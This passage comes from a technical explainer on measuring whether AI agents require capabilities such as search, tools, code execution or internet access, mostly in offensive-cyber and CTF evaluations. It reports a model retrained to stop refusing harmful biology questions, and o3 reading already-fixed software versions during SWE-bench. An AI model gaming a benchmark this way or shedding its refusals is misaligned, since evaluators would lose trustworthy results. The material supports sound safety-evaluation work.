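|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known programs | 50 | 10 | 4 | 36 | 34 |
| Custom software | 10 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 6 |

On the well-known programs, 30 of the runs that used search would have succeeded without it. Only 10 of the runs with search failed, so at least 20 of those 30 were among the 50 successes and didn't need search. On the custom software, all 10 successes may have needed it. So at most 40 of the 60 successes across both types needed search, and the upper bound on PN falls from 1 to 0.67. The lower bound is still 0.40.

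Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021), in *Causes of Effects*, give an example in which this makes an even larger difference. Of the patients who took a drug, 68% recovered, compared with 54% of those who didn't. But men were more likely both to take the drug and to recover. Before separating men from women, the researchers could say only that between 0% and 29.7% of patients would recover with the drug but not without it. Separating them lowered the upper limit to 1%.

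The bounds also have sampling error, because the success rates come from a limited number of runs. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the usual standard error for a success rate S over n independent trials as √(S(1 − S)/n). For 20% of 200 runs this is 2.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 14.5% to 25.5%. Across that interval, the lower bound on PN ranges from 0.22 to 0.58, before allowing for sampling error in the logs.

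### Replaying a single run

An evaluator can return an agent to an earlier state and let it continue under different conditions. Canale and Soulis (2026) use this in *ReplayRCA* to test whether a language model can find the decisive mistake in another agent's failed run. They restore the environment to its state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with one the model proposes, and let the agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also run the agent five times from the same state with its original action, because an agent may succeed on another try without any help. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

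The same procedure could estimate whether an agent needed search in a particular run. The evaluator would restore a successful run to the point just before its first search, then let the agent continue several times with search and several times without. If the agent succeeded in all five continuations with search and in only one without, the original success probably depended on search.

Canale and Soulis's results show why the placebo is important. They replayed 65 successful runs from an early step, with the agent's own action unchanged, and discarded the 24 that succeeded again in fewer than four of five continuations. An evaluator who replayed those 24 runs only with search removed would see many failures and could wrongly attribute them to the missing tool.

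Replays vary because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that models on shared servers can vary even when the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, is zero, partly because their calculations depend on how many requests the server handles at once. Shah therefore treats the result of an intervention as a distribution over outcomes. For a single break-in, an evaluator can estimate the probability that the run would have failed without search, but usually can't say for certain whether it would have.

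Replay also requires an environment that the evaluator can restore exactly. Canale and Soulis used a simulated back office of an online shop and checked that every recorded action produced byte-for-byte the same output when replayed. Restoring the environment would be much harder for an agent on the live internet, where pages change and the agent's earlier actions may have had lasting effects.

### When no attempt succeeds

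Suppose that another agent makes 50 attempts without search and fails every time. Its observed residual success is zero, but its true success rate may not be. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p) to the power of 50. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound,

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

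If the agent's true success rate were above 5.8%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every time. For n failures in a row, this upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

At 5.8% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.058)^20, or about 70%. This is an upper bound, and the true chance may well be zero. But the evaluator can't use these 50 failures to assure anyone that an attacker with 20 attempts would fail. To bring the upper bound for 20 attempts down to 5%, the evaluator would need about 1,170 attempts with no successes.

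*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same mathematics to tests in which evaluators try to get harmful answers out of a model. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a test of 313 prompts has a 73.1% chance of finding none. Finding none in 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest test in that review, still leaves an upper bound of one in 701 on the rate of harmful answers.

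The number of attempts doesn't mean much unless the evaluator also explains what counts as an attempt. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results of zero or nearly zero from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task, whereas Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each. Google counted a Gemini challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity. None of these counts can simply be used as n in the formula for independent attempts, and a "0%" reported alone can't be interpreted at all.

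Evaluators can also miss successes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that readers who see a drug reported as having no side effects ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. For a break-in test, the equivalent would be to check whether the scoring program recognises every way of getting in. If it checks only whether the agent stole a particular file, it may record a failure even when the agent took full control of the server.

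### Tasks that are too hard or too different

The 70% figure also depends on the agent having the same chance of success on every attempt, but servers differ. An average success rate of 5.8% could mean that every attempt on every server has a 5.8% chance, in which case 20 attempts on any one server have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. It could also mean that the agent can always get into 5.8% of servers and never into the rest, in which case 20 attempts on one randomly chosen server have only a 5.8% chance. An attacker who tries 20 different servers has about a 70% chance of getting into at least one in both cases. The relevant figure therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to get into a particular server or any server.

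A removal experiment that reports only pass@8, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, could miss a large loss of reliability. *Bank-World* (2026) tested several models on 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each task. In one setting, two models that the paper calls Grok and Sol each solved 20 of the 25 tasks at least once, but Sol solved eight tasks on every attempt and Grok solved only one.

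An evaluator who looks through the results for individual tasks that the agent can't solve without the capability may pick out tasks it failed by chance. Suppose the 200 runs without search consisted of ten attempts at each of 20 servers. If the agent's true success rate was 20% on every server, it would have about an 11% chance of failing all ten attempts at any one of them. On average, the agent would fail every attempt on about two of the 20 servers by chance, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that breaking into those two requires search. Ten failures in a row leave an upper bound of 26% on the success rate per attempt, so the evaluator should make many more attempts on those servers before drawing any conclusion.

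Repeated attempts at the same server also provide less information about servers in general than attempts at different servers. In the extreme case, where all ten attempts at a server have the same result, 200 runs provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the standard error of the overall success rate rises from 2.8 to 8.9 percentage points. The usual remedy is clustered standard errors, which treat attempts at the same task as a group. According to *evalci* (2026), these can be more than three times as large as the standard errors researchers typically report. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates limits on the chance that an agent completes a task within a set number of attempts, and warns that these limits depend on assumptions that audits don't test.

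#### Floor effects

If an agent fails many of a test's tasks even with full access, removing a very important capability will lower its success rate only slightly. For example, if an agent solves 10 of 100 tasks with search and 4 without it, its success rate falls by only 6 percentage points, even though it solves 60% fewer tasks.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, had this problem when they measured how useful individual documents were to a language model answering questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's answers averaged 0.017 with a document and 0.012 without one. The researchers acknowledge that a low usefulness score often meant only that the model had failed both with and without the document.

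An evaluator can avoid floor effects by choosing tasks that the agent solves with full access. But if the evaluator chooses every task that the agent solved once, some of those successes will have been lucky. If the agent has a 20% chance of solving a task, it will usually fail on the next attempt whether or not it has search. The evaluator should therefore choose the tasks using one set of runs, then measure the effect of the removal using new runs in both conditions.

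### Comparing results task by task

An evaluator who runs every task with and without the capability can compare the two results for each task. This paired analysis is usually much more informative than comparing the two averages, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired analysis for comparing models, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which it was several times more powerful.

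Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks once with search and once without. It solves 30 with search and 20 without. The paired outcomes in either column of this table would produce these totals.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in both conditions | 18 | 5 |
| Solved only with search | 12 | 25 |
| Solved only without search | 2 | 15 |
| Solved in neither condition | 68 | 55 |

McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose result changed. If search made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction. In case A, 14 tasks changed, and 12 of them favoured search. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. In case B, 40 tasks changed and split 25 to 15. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. An evaluator who compared only the averages would get the same answer in both cases.

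In case A, removing search made the agent fail 12 tasks it had solved before and solve almost no new ones, as one would expect if search helps and does no harm. In case B, the agent solved 15 tasks only when search was unavailable. Either search often does harm, which violates monotonicity, or the agent's results vary a lot between attempts. To tell which, the evaluator can run the full-access condition twice. If the results for about 40 tasks also change between those two runs, most of the changes in case B are probably noise.

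With few tasks, even a good design can't settle much. In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex solved 9 of 25 tasks in a version that included Grafana, a tool for reading a system's logs, and 6 in a version without any of the external tools under study. Both results held up when the researchers repeated them. In the best case for the tools, the agent solved the same six tasks in both versions and three more with Grafana. Even then, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The stronger finding is that the agent didn't require the tools for six of the tasks, because it solved them without the tools.

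Equal averages can be even more misleading. An agent that solves 30 tasks with search and 30 without may be solving the same 30, in which case search makes no difference. It may also be solving 30 different tasks, in which case search helps with 30 tasks and hurts with the other 30. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) measures this overlap for two agents that use tools to work with images, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, it also solved 93.2% in at least one of two settings without them. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. These figures probably overstate the overlap somewhat, because the agents had two chances to solve each problem without tools. Still, the tools could have been necessary for only a few of the problems the agents solved with them.

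### When records and experiments disagree

An evaluator with both logs and a removal experiment can check how often successful runs used the capability and whether the agent still succeeds without it. In this table, removal "ends success" if residual success falls below the evaluator's chosen threshold.

| | Removal ends success | Removal does not end success |
|---|---|---|
| Most successes used the capability | The agent probably requires it for these tasks and within this budget, unless the removal also damaged something else. | The agent relies on it but can manage without it, either because it has a substitute or because of a leak. |
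| Few successes used the capability | The results conflict. The logs may have missed some uses, the removal may have damaged something else, or the two sets of runs may have differed. | The agent does not require it, although it may help with a few tasks. |

The break-in example belongs in the upper right. Search appeared in 94% of the successful runs, but the agents still succeeded in 20% of runs without it. Records alone are most misleading in this situation, because the agents really did use the capability and it may even have produced the success. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* labelled some runs as showing a "genuine contribution" from tools, but the same agent without tools had already solved most of the problems in those runs.

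The lower left is the most surprising combination and usually means something has gone wrong. Suppose only 10 of the 64 successful runs in the logs had used search. The other 54 succeeded without it, so by the consistency condition at least 54 of 200 runs, or 27%, should still succeed after search is removed. If none do, the evaluator shouldn't conclude that the agent requires search. Perhaps the evaluator disabled search by cutting the whole network connection, which the agent needed to reach the server. Or the logs may have recorded only calls to the search function and missed pages the agent downloaded through the command line.

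Researchers can disagree in a similar way when they judge by appearances whether an agent needed something. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. For one question, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but didn't mention her party. The agent needed that name to know whom to search for next, even though the passage looks useless by itself.

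To find out how common this is, the researchers deleted one document at a time and replayed the rest of the run, giving 23,322 comparisons. In 35.72% of them, the document looked useless to a model that saw only the document and the question, yet deleting it made the agent do worse overall. In another 2.18%, the document looked useful but deleting it did no harm. The correlation between apparent usefulness and the effect of deletion was −0.026, which is almost zero.

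The 35.72% figure is weaker evidence of necessity than it seems. The measure combined the quality of the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of steps, so a document could count as important merely because the agent took longer without it. On average, deleting a document slightly improved the final answer. The researchers also compared each altered run with the original run, without a placebo replay that deleted nothing. Some of the apparent harm may therefore come from ordinary variation between runs, and improvements in other runs may have cancelled it out in the average.

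## Removing tools

Tools are usually the easiest capability to withhold because they are part of the scaffold, so an evaluator can switch one off without changing the model. It is harder to tell what the agent has lost. Suppose an evaluator removes an agent's port scanner, a program that checks which services a computer offers over a network. If the agent still has a command line, it may find another scanner there or write a short program to do the same checks. The experiment then tests only whether the agent requires that particular scanner, rather than the ability to scan.

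### Tools, functions and general computing access

A function is the job a tool does, such as scanning a network or editing a file. An agent has general computing access if it can run commands or code that it chooses. Such an agent can replace many missing tools, as long as the model knows how and the budget allows.

| What the evaluator removes | Example | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
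| A tool | One port scanner | Scan with another program, or write one |
| A function | Every means of scanning | Attack services it already knows about |
| General computing access | The command line and all other ways to run code | Read the files it receives, reason about them and answer |

To remove a function, an evaluator often has to change the environment as well as the list of tools. For example, a firewall could block scanning traffic no matter which program produces it. Removing a component named after a function may not remove the function. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) adds five components to agents for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for a system's weaknesses), each supporting a particular function, such as planning. Removing the planning component wouldn't stop an agent from planning, because the model can still plan in its own reasoning.

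Published results rarely show how an agent made up for a missing tool. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) surveys 100 papers. Of these, 51 report how often the agent succeeded or completed its task, but only one reports how accurately the agent called its tools, although nearly all the agents used them.

### Removing the ability to run code

In a Delft University of Technology thesis, *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, Iordache (2026) tested what happens when an agent loses general computing access. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the agent has to break a deliberately weak system to find hidden text, the flag. Iordache gave 15 challenges from AICrypto, a cryptography benchmark, to three models: Claude 4.5 Haiku and two versions of Grok 4.1, one of them built for longer reasoning.

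In the first condition, the agent could only read the challenge files and reason. In the second, it could also run Python with the standard library. In the third, it could install any package, use command-line programs and connect to the internet. Each model attempted every challenge three times in each condition, for a total of 405 runs. Each run was limited to five minutes and 25 steps.

| Condition | Successful runs (of 135) | Challenges solved at least once (of 15) |
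|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 7 (5%) | 2 |
| Python | 58 (43%) | 9 |
| Full toolkit | 53 (39%) | 10 |

The effect of Python depended heavily on the type of challenge. Seven concerned RSA, an encryption method that relies on exact arithmetic with very large numbers. Agents never solved these by reasoning alone, but succeeded in 57% of runs with Python, which does the arithmetic exactly. A language model doing it in text has to get every digit right. On the two classical ciphers, which an agent can sometimes break by spotting patterns in the text, agents did about as well by reasoning alone as with Python (5 successes in 18 runs, compared with 4). Haiku solved one of them, Greek Cipher, on all three attempts without running any code.

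The RSA result is good evidence that the agents required Python for those challenges. They failed in all 63 runs without it, which puts the 95% upper bound on their success rate at about 4.6% if the runs were independent. Few substitutes were left, because an agent that can't run code can't build a replacement for Python. None of the models solved any of the three challenges on stream ciphers and hash functions in any condition, so those runs provide no evidence about which tools the agents require.

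Iordache imposed the restrictions through prompts that hid the forbidden capabilities. The prompts also repeated the rules at every step, because the models tended to ignore instructions after the first five to ten steps. An agent that broke the rules and ran code would have made Python look less necessary than it is, so rule-breaking can't explain the large drop. The choice of challenges is more likely to have exaggerated the drop, because Iordache mostly picked problems on which tools should help. The 38-point gain from Python may be much larger than the gain across all of AICrypto.

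### When the agent keeps a command line

In most tool-removal experiments, the agent loses some named tools but keeps general computing access. An early dispute over such tools concerned InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 challenges at about high-school level. In 2024, Abramovich and colleagues built EnIGMA, an agent that could use interactive tools, programs such as debuggers that stay open and accept one command after another. It solved 72 of the 100 challenges, and its developers credited the interactive tools with much of its success.

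Later that year, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, solved 81 of 85 challenges with an agent that had no interactive tools. It couldn't open a text editor, for instance, so it changed files with basic commands. The researchers had excluded 15 challenges, 12 of them because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. Even if all 15 counted as failures, the agent would have solved 81 out of 100, more than EnIGMA did.

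This comparison shows that interactive tools are not required for those 81 challenges, since one agent solving them without such tools is enough to establish that, whatever else is different about the agent. It can't measure how much interactive tools help, because Turtayev and colleagues also changed the prompts, added a planning step and gave the agent five attempts at each challenge.

Turtayev and colleagues also changed their own agent one part at a time.

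| Change to the agent | Challenges solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| No extra tools or packages installed | 78 |
| 10 steps per attempt instead of 30 | 77 |
| No structured output, a setting that makes the model answer in a fixed format | 73 |
| A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, for reasoning and actions | 71 |

Without the extra packages, the agent solved only three fewer challenges, a smaller drop than when structured output was removed. It still had a command line and could write its own Python, so it often didn't need the packages. The difference could also be due to chance, and because the agent had five attempts, it could have become less reliable without solving many fewer challenges. Some challenges may not have required any tools. When the researchers told the agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got nine right, perhaps because some answers were in the model's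 training data.

#### A comparison from ordinary programming

Software engineering has had a similar dispute over whether coding agents need special tools for reading and editing files. In 2024, SWE-agent solved 10.7 percentage points more problems with specially designed tools than with a plain command line. A later agent, mini-SWE-agent, used only a command line and solved more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems.

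Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5, with three sets of tools. The first set was the agent's usual tools. The second included a command line and tools for reading files but none for editing them. The third was a single tool that ran Python and shell commands. The agents attempted 93 computing tasks and 100 problems that required changes to existing software, three times each with every set of tools.

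Success rates hardly changed. The difference between the single-tool condition and the cheaper of the other two ranged from −1.7 to +2.5 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Without their editing tools, the agents could still edit a file by writing a script that changed it. The experiment therefore tested particular tools and left general computing access in place.

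The substitute did affect efficiency. On the software problems, Claude Code wrote 40% more text with the single tool, partly because it had to express every edit as a script. Codex's total costs on the same problems fell by 20%, because it could combine several operations into one call. Success rates alone don't show these differences. They matter for claims that an agent requires a capability, because a substitute that works within a large budget may exceed a smaller one.

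#### Whether the model can build the substitute

The usefulness of a command line depends on how well the model can use it. Anthropic compared two of its older models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a simulated network based on the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. One set of tools was a command line with standard security programs. The other was Incalmo, a toolkit that provides single commands for whole stages of an attack, such as finding computers or breaking into one.

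With the command line, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, decided that the environment was too restricted and gave up before finding any targets. With Incalmo, it copied the files from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without Incalmo in two of five trials. Sonnet 3.5 depended on Incalmo for functions that Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes perform itself.

Two successes in five trials show that Sonnet 4.5 didn't strictly require Incalmo on this network, but the 95% interval for its success rate is wide, at roughly 5% to 85%. On five of the nine networks Anthropic tested, Sonnet 4.5 still couldn't make meaningful progress without the toolkit. Such findings can go out of date quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI available in April 2026 put offensive cyber capabilities within reach of far more people than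 the language models of 2025 had. Participants in their earlier study had generally struggled even with AI assistance.

A stronger model doesn't always use an available substitute. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) studies agents that can act only through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. When an agent's login credentials expired, the error message often recommended a terminal command that the agent couldn't run, even though a login tool was available. The agents recovered in 45% of cases, compared with 84% when the message named the login tool instead. A one-sentence prompt from the agent's developer worked almost as well. GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the newest models in the study, stopped in almost every trial with expired credentials.

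The agents had a way to log in again without a terminal but didn't use it, which is a problem of elicitation. An evaluator who saw only the original failures might conclude that they required a terminal. Before concluding that an agent requires a missing tool, an evaluator should give it a prompt that accurately describes the remaining tools and see whether it still fails.

### When more tools lower success

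In Iordache's experiment, agents with the full toolkit succeeded five fewer times than agents with Python alone. That is a drop of 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 points if the runs were independent, so the difference may be due to chance.

| Model | Success with Python | Success with the full toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | 40% | 40% |
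| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 49% | 53% |

Iordache suggests that a model needs a certain level of reasoning ability to manage a large toolkit, and that below this level extra tools hinder it. Haiku's runs fit this explanation. With the full toolkit, its successful runs took 18% more steps, and two of its 45 runs crashed, typically because of faulty installation commands or conflicting packages. But three models are too few to establish a threshold, and Haiku's decline amounts to only seven runs.

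The time limit may also explain the full toolkit's disadvantage. Agents with the full toolkit had to find and install packages themselves, and the time this took counted towards the five-minute limit. On the nine challenges that agents solved in both conditions, successful runs took an average of 83 seconds with the full toolkit and 69 with Python alone. If Iordache had installed the packages in advance or allowed an hour, the disadvantage might have disappeared. The experiment measured the combined effect of having more tools and having to set them up.

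The effect of the extra tools also varied between challenges. Across the seven RSA challenges, the agents succeeded in 36 of 63 runs with Python and 34 with the full toolkit. On one of them, BabyRSA 2019, successes rose from one to eight out of nine runs, because the agents could use a library function that finds the next prime number. On the other six, successes fell from 35 to 26.

Iordache's results table also shows one more challenge solved with the full toolkit than with Python alone. That challenge, Valentines Day, was solved in one of nine runs with the full toolkit. Nine failures with Python alone are consistent with a success rate as high as 28%, so this is very weak evidence that the challenge requires the full toolkit.

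Cases like these violate monotonicity, the assumption that having a capability never turns a success into a failure. Unneeded tools can hurt an agent because their descriptions take up space in the prompt and the agent can waste time on the wrong tool, even though it could in principle ignore them. Yang and colleagues use the term "tool-use tax" for the harm from including a tool's description in the prompt. A tool helps overall only if its benefit outweighs that harm.

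Haiku succeeded 24% of the time with every tool, but an attacker could give it fewer tools and get 40%. For a hazardous task, the evaluator should therefore use the agent's best result with any set of tools as the baseline, even if that isn't the largest set, and compare success after a removal against it. Otherwise, a removal could appear not to hurt the agent's performance only because the baseline was unusually weak.

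### The same model in a different client

The software that connects the model to its tools can matter as much as the tools. In *Determinants and Limits of LLM Security-Tool Orchestration*, Gerard, Zeghaider and Guo (2026) studied HexStrike-AI, an open-source system that gives models access to more than 150 security tools. They used 86 challenges from picoCTF, the practice platform that also supplied the InterCode-CTF challenges. They tested three tool-access regimes with three pairings of a model and a client, the part of the scaffold that drives the model and passes on its tool requests. They ran each challenge once for every combination of regime and pairing, which made 774 trials.

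Gerard and colleagues found that two clients driving the same DeepSeek model differed in performance by a factor of 2.1, though they showed this for only one model and say it may not hold for others. If changing the client can halve an agent's success, an evaluator has to use the same client in both conditions of a removal experiment. Even then, an agent that fails without a tool in a poor client may succeed without it in a better one.

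One purpose of the three regimes was to test whether confining an agent to HexStrike-AI's own tools helps. A confined agent loses outside tools but still has more than 150 tools, so it probably loses few functions. The agents solved 55.4% of all trials, but this figure averages over the three regimes, so it doesn't measure the effect of confinement.

Gerard and colleagues then corrected faulty tools, changed how the agents behaved, added 11 new tools and reran the failed trials. The overall solve rate rose to 72.0%. They concluded that the remaining failures came from the model's reasoning or the environment, not from missing tools.

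The increase is probably real but overstated. The researchers reran only the failures, so a trial could change from failure to success but not the other way, and some would have succeeded on a second try without any improvements. In a separate check, 17 of 20 repeated tests gave the same verdict every time, which suggests that luck played a limited part. The researchers also acknowledge that they evaluated the improvements on the same challenges they used to develop them.

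Their explanation of the remaining failures is harder to test. Poor reasoning and a missing tool aren't always separate causes, because a tool can take over a step that the model reasons badly about. On the Equifax network, Sonnet 3.5 misunderstood its situation and gave up, which could have been mistaken for a pure reasoning failure, but it succeeded once Incalmo handled the technical steps. Adding the 11 new tools wasn't enough to solve the remaining challenges, but a different tool might have helped with some of them.

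### Removing tools together

When two tools can do the same job, the evaluator has to remove both to find out whether the agent needs the capability they provide, as with the password that an agent could either look up or recall. The simplest experiment is a 2 by 2 design, which tests the agent with both tools, with each one alone, and with neither. Suppose an agent can scan a network with either a port scanner or a Python script it writes, and the evaluator runs it 200 times in each of the four conditions.

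| | Python available | Python removed |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner available | 40% | 36% |
| Scanner removed | 38% | 4% |

Removing the scanner lowers success by 2 percentage points if the agent has Python and by 32 points if it doesn't. The difference between these effects is the interaction. If S is the success rate, with a first subscript of 1 when the scanner is available and a second subscript of 1 when Python is, the interaction is

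$$I = S_{11} - S_{01} - S_{10} + S_{00}$$

The interaction here is 0.40 − 0.38 − 0.36 + 0.04, or −0.30. A negative interaction suggests that the tools are substitutes, while a positive one suggests that they are complements, meaning that each is more useful when the agent has the other.

The conditions with only one tool removed also show whether the agent lost other abilities it needed. If the agent needed Python for many things besides scanning, removing Python alone would have lowered its success rate by much more than 4 points. The drop to 4% with both tools removed therefore probably comes from losing both ways to scan.

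*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent with two additions. One retrieves written knowledge about CTF techniques, and the other provides interactive command lines and more advanced tools. Together they raised the number of InterCode-CTF challenges solved from 39 to 73. These two totals don't show how much each addition helps without the other.

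| Challenges solved with either addition alone | Interaction | Loss from removing one addition |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | −28 | 3 |
| 56 | 0 | 17 |
| 42 | +28 | 31 |

In the first row, each addition looks almost unnecessary when removed alone, but the agent would solve 34 fewer challenges if both were removed. In the last row, removing either one loses nearly the whole gain. Adding the two separate losses gives 6 challenges in the first row and 62 in the last, and the sum matches the correct total only in the middle row.

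The interaction between two tools depends on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or as ratios. Suppose an attack has two independent stages and each tool doubles the chance of completing a different stage. The agent might succeed 80% of the time with both tools, 40% with either one alone and 20% with neither. Removing a tool halves the success rate whether or not the other is present, yet the interaction is +20 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore report all four success rates along with the interaction. If those rates have about the same sampling error, measuring the interaction as precisely as the effect of one removal takes twice as many runs per condition.

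Biologists have the same problem when they disable genes to find out what they do. In experiments in the early 1990s, mice without the gene MyoD still formed skeletal muscle, and so did mice without the related gene Myf5. Mice lacking both genes formed none. Each gene could compensate for the loss of the other, so their role in forming muscle became clear only when both were disabled.

With n tools there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten tools make 1,024 and HexStrike-AI's 150 would make more than 10⁴⁵. Removing at most two tools at a time reduces the number for ten tools to 56 conditions, including the one with full access. But if an agent has three ways to scan a network, removing any two leaves the third, so an experiment limited to pairs can't show that the agent requires scanning.

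Grouping the tools by function reduces the number of conditions to test. The evaluator removes every known scanning tool at once, then restores each one alone. With five such tools, this takes seven conditions (all five, none, and each one alone) instead of the 32 needed to test every combination. If the agent fails with none and succeeds with each one alone, it requires scanning but no particular scanner. If it still succeeds with none, the transcripts may show a way of scanning that the evaluator had missed.

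## Cutting off internet access

An agent that loses one tool can often do the same job with another. An agent that loses its internet connection loses several abilities at once:

- looking up facts, such as which versions of a program have a known flaw
- finding a published solution to the exact task it is attempting
- downloading software
- reaching its target, if the target is online
- communicating, for example by sending copied files to another computer or exchanging messages with other agents

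An agent may succeed less often offline because it can't look up general facts, download programs or copy published solutions, and each explanation has different practical implications. If the agent needed general facts, restricting search may hinder a real attacker. If it needed a program, an attacker could get around the restriction by installing the program beforehand. If it was copying a published solution, its online success is poor evidence of how it would do against a target nobody has written about. Iordache's cryptography experiment couldn't separate these explanations, because the full toolkit added internet access, command-line programs and new packages together.

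### Restoring the connection in steps

An evaluator can separate most of these functions by restoring internet access in steps. The table gives invented success rates for an agent attacking test servers, which it can reach in every condition.

| Condition | What the agent can reach besides the target | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing | 12% |
| Package mirror only | A local copy of a software library | 20% |
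| Frozen document store | The mirror and a fixed collection of saved pages, none with solutions | 31% |
| Filtered search | The mirror and the live web, except pages with known solutions | 34% |
| Open web | Everything | 52% |

The increase from each row to the next estimates what the added access contributes. Software downloads add 8 percentage points and reference material adds 11. The live web adds only 3, which could come from newer pages, a wider choice of pages or communication. Published solutions add 18, almost half of the total. An evaluator who tested only the first and last conditions would see success fall from 52% to 12% and might conclude that the agent's hacking ability depends heavily on the internet.

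These contributions can depend on the order in which the evaluator restores access. If a downloadable program's manual contains the same facts as the saved pages, whichever source the agent gets first will seem more important.

The conditions are also hard to keep separate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) allowed internet access so that agents could install the packages they needed for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real bugs in published software. In 2025 CAISI reported from its logs that OpenAI's o3 had also used this access to read newer versions of the software, in which the bug was already fixed. A package mirror therefore has to exclude versions of the software released after the fix.

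*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity under a similar set of conditions. It compared normal search with no search, search without the website Hugging Face, search of Hugging Face alone, and search limited to pages published before the test came out. Hugging Face hosts many of the datasets researchers use to test AI. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions; SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers; and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

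Search roughly tripled the score of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, on HLE and more than doubled it on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of these gains. Limiting search to pages from before the tests' release also lowered scores on both tests, but they stayed well above the scores without search, so the older pages were useful. The limit may have let some newer pages through, because it relied on dates that not every page has. On GPQA, scores hardly changed in any condition, which means the agents didn't require search for most of the questions they could answer.

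### Browsing in biology and cybersecurity tests

OpenAI studied browsing in two hazardous domains before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. For biology, they trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing harmful requests, to use a web browser while it reasoned, and to answer specialist questions. They then compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3 and with open-weight models from other developers.

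Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to two changes, the browser and the end of refusals. An evaluator needs to separate their effects by comparing the retrained model with and without its browser. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. Comparing it with the retrained model and its browser would make the internet look indispensable, even if the retrained model could have answered many of the questions offline.

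Comparisons between different models are even harder to interpret. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's models could browse when they answered the long biology questions. Three open-weight competitors, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, had neither a browser nor the extra training. Yet Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference between the retrained gpt-oss and these three models. This shows that a model can reach about the same score on those questions without browsing, but not how much browsing helped gpt-oss.

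In four other biology tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, DeepSeek R1-0528 had a browser too. The retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 on average and did about as well as o3. This comparison is fairer, although OpenAI is somewhat uncertain about the software that connected R1 to its browser.

The model card also reports each gpt-oss model's scores on general academic tests with and without tools. Tools raised the score of gpt-oss-120b from 14.9% to 19.0% on HLE, but only from 80.1% to 80.9% on GPQA. They raised the smaller gpt-oss-20b from 10.9% to 17.3% on HLE, above the larger model's score without tools. OpenAI had trained both models to use Python as well as a browser, so the gains aren't necessarily due to internet access.

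In cybersecurity, browsing seems to have mattered much less. Wallace and colleagues trained another version of gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a command line and a browser. After this training, 74% of the time it didn't try to browse, and only 4% of the time did it find something useful by browsing. If the automatic classifier that produced these figures was right, the agent would have succeeded almost as often without internet access.

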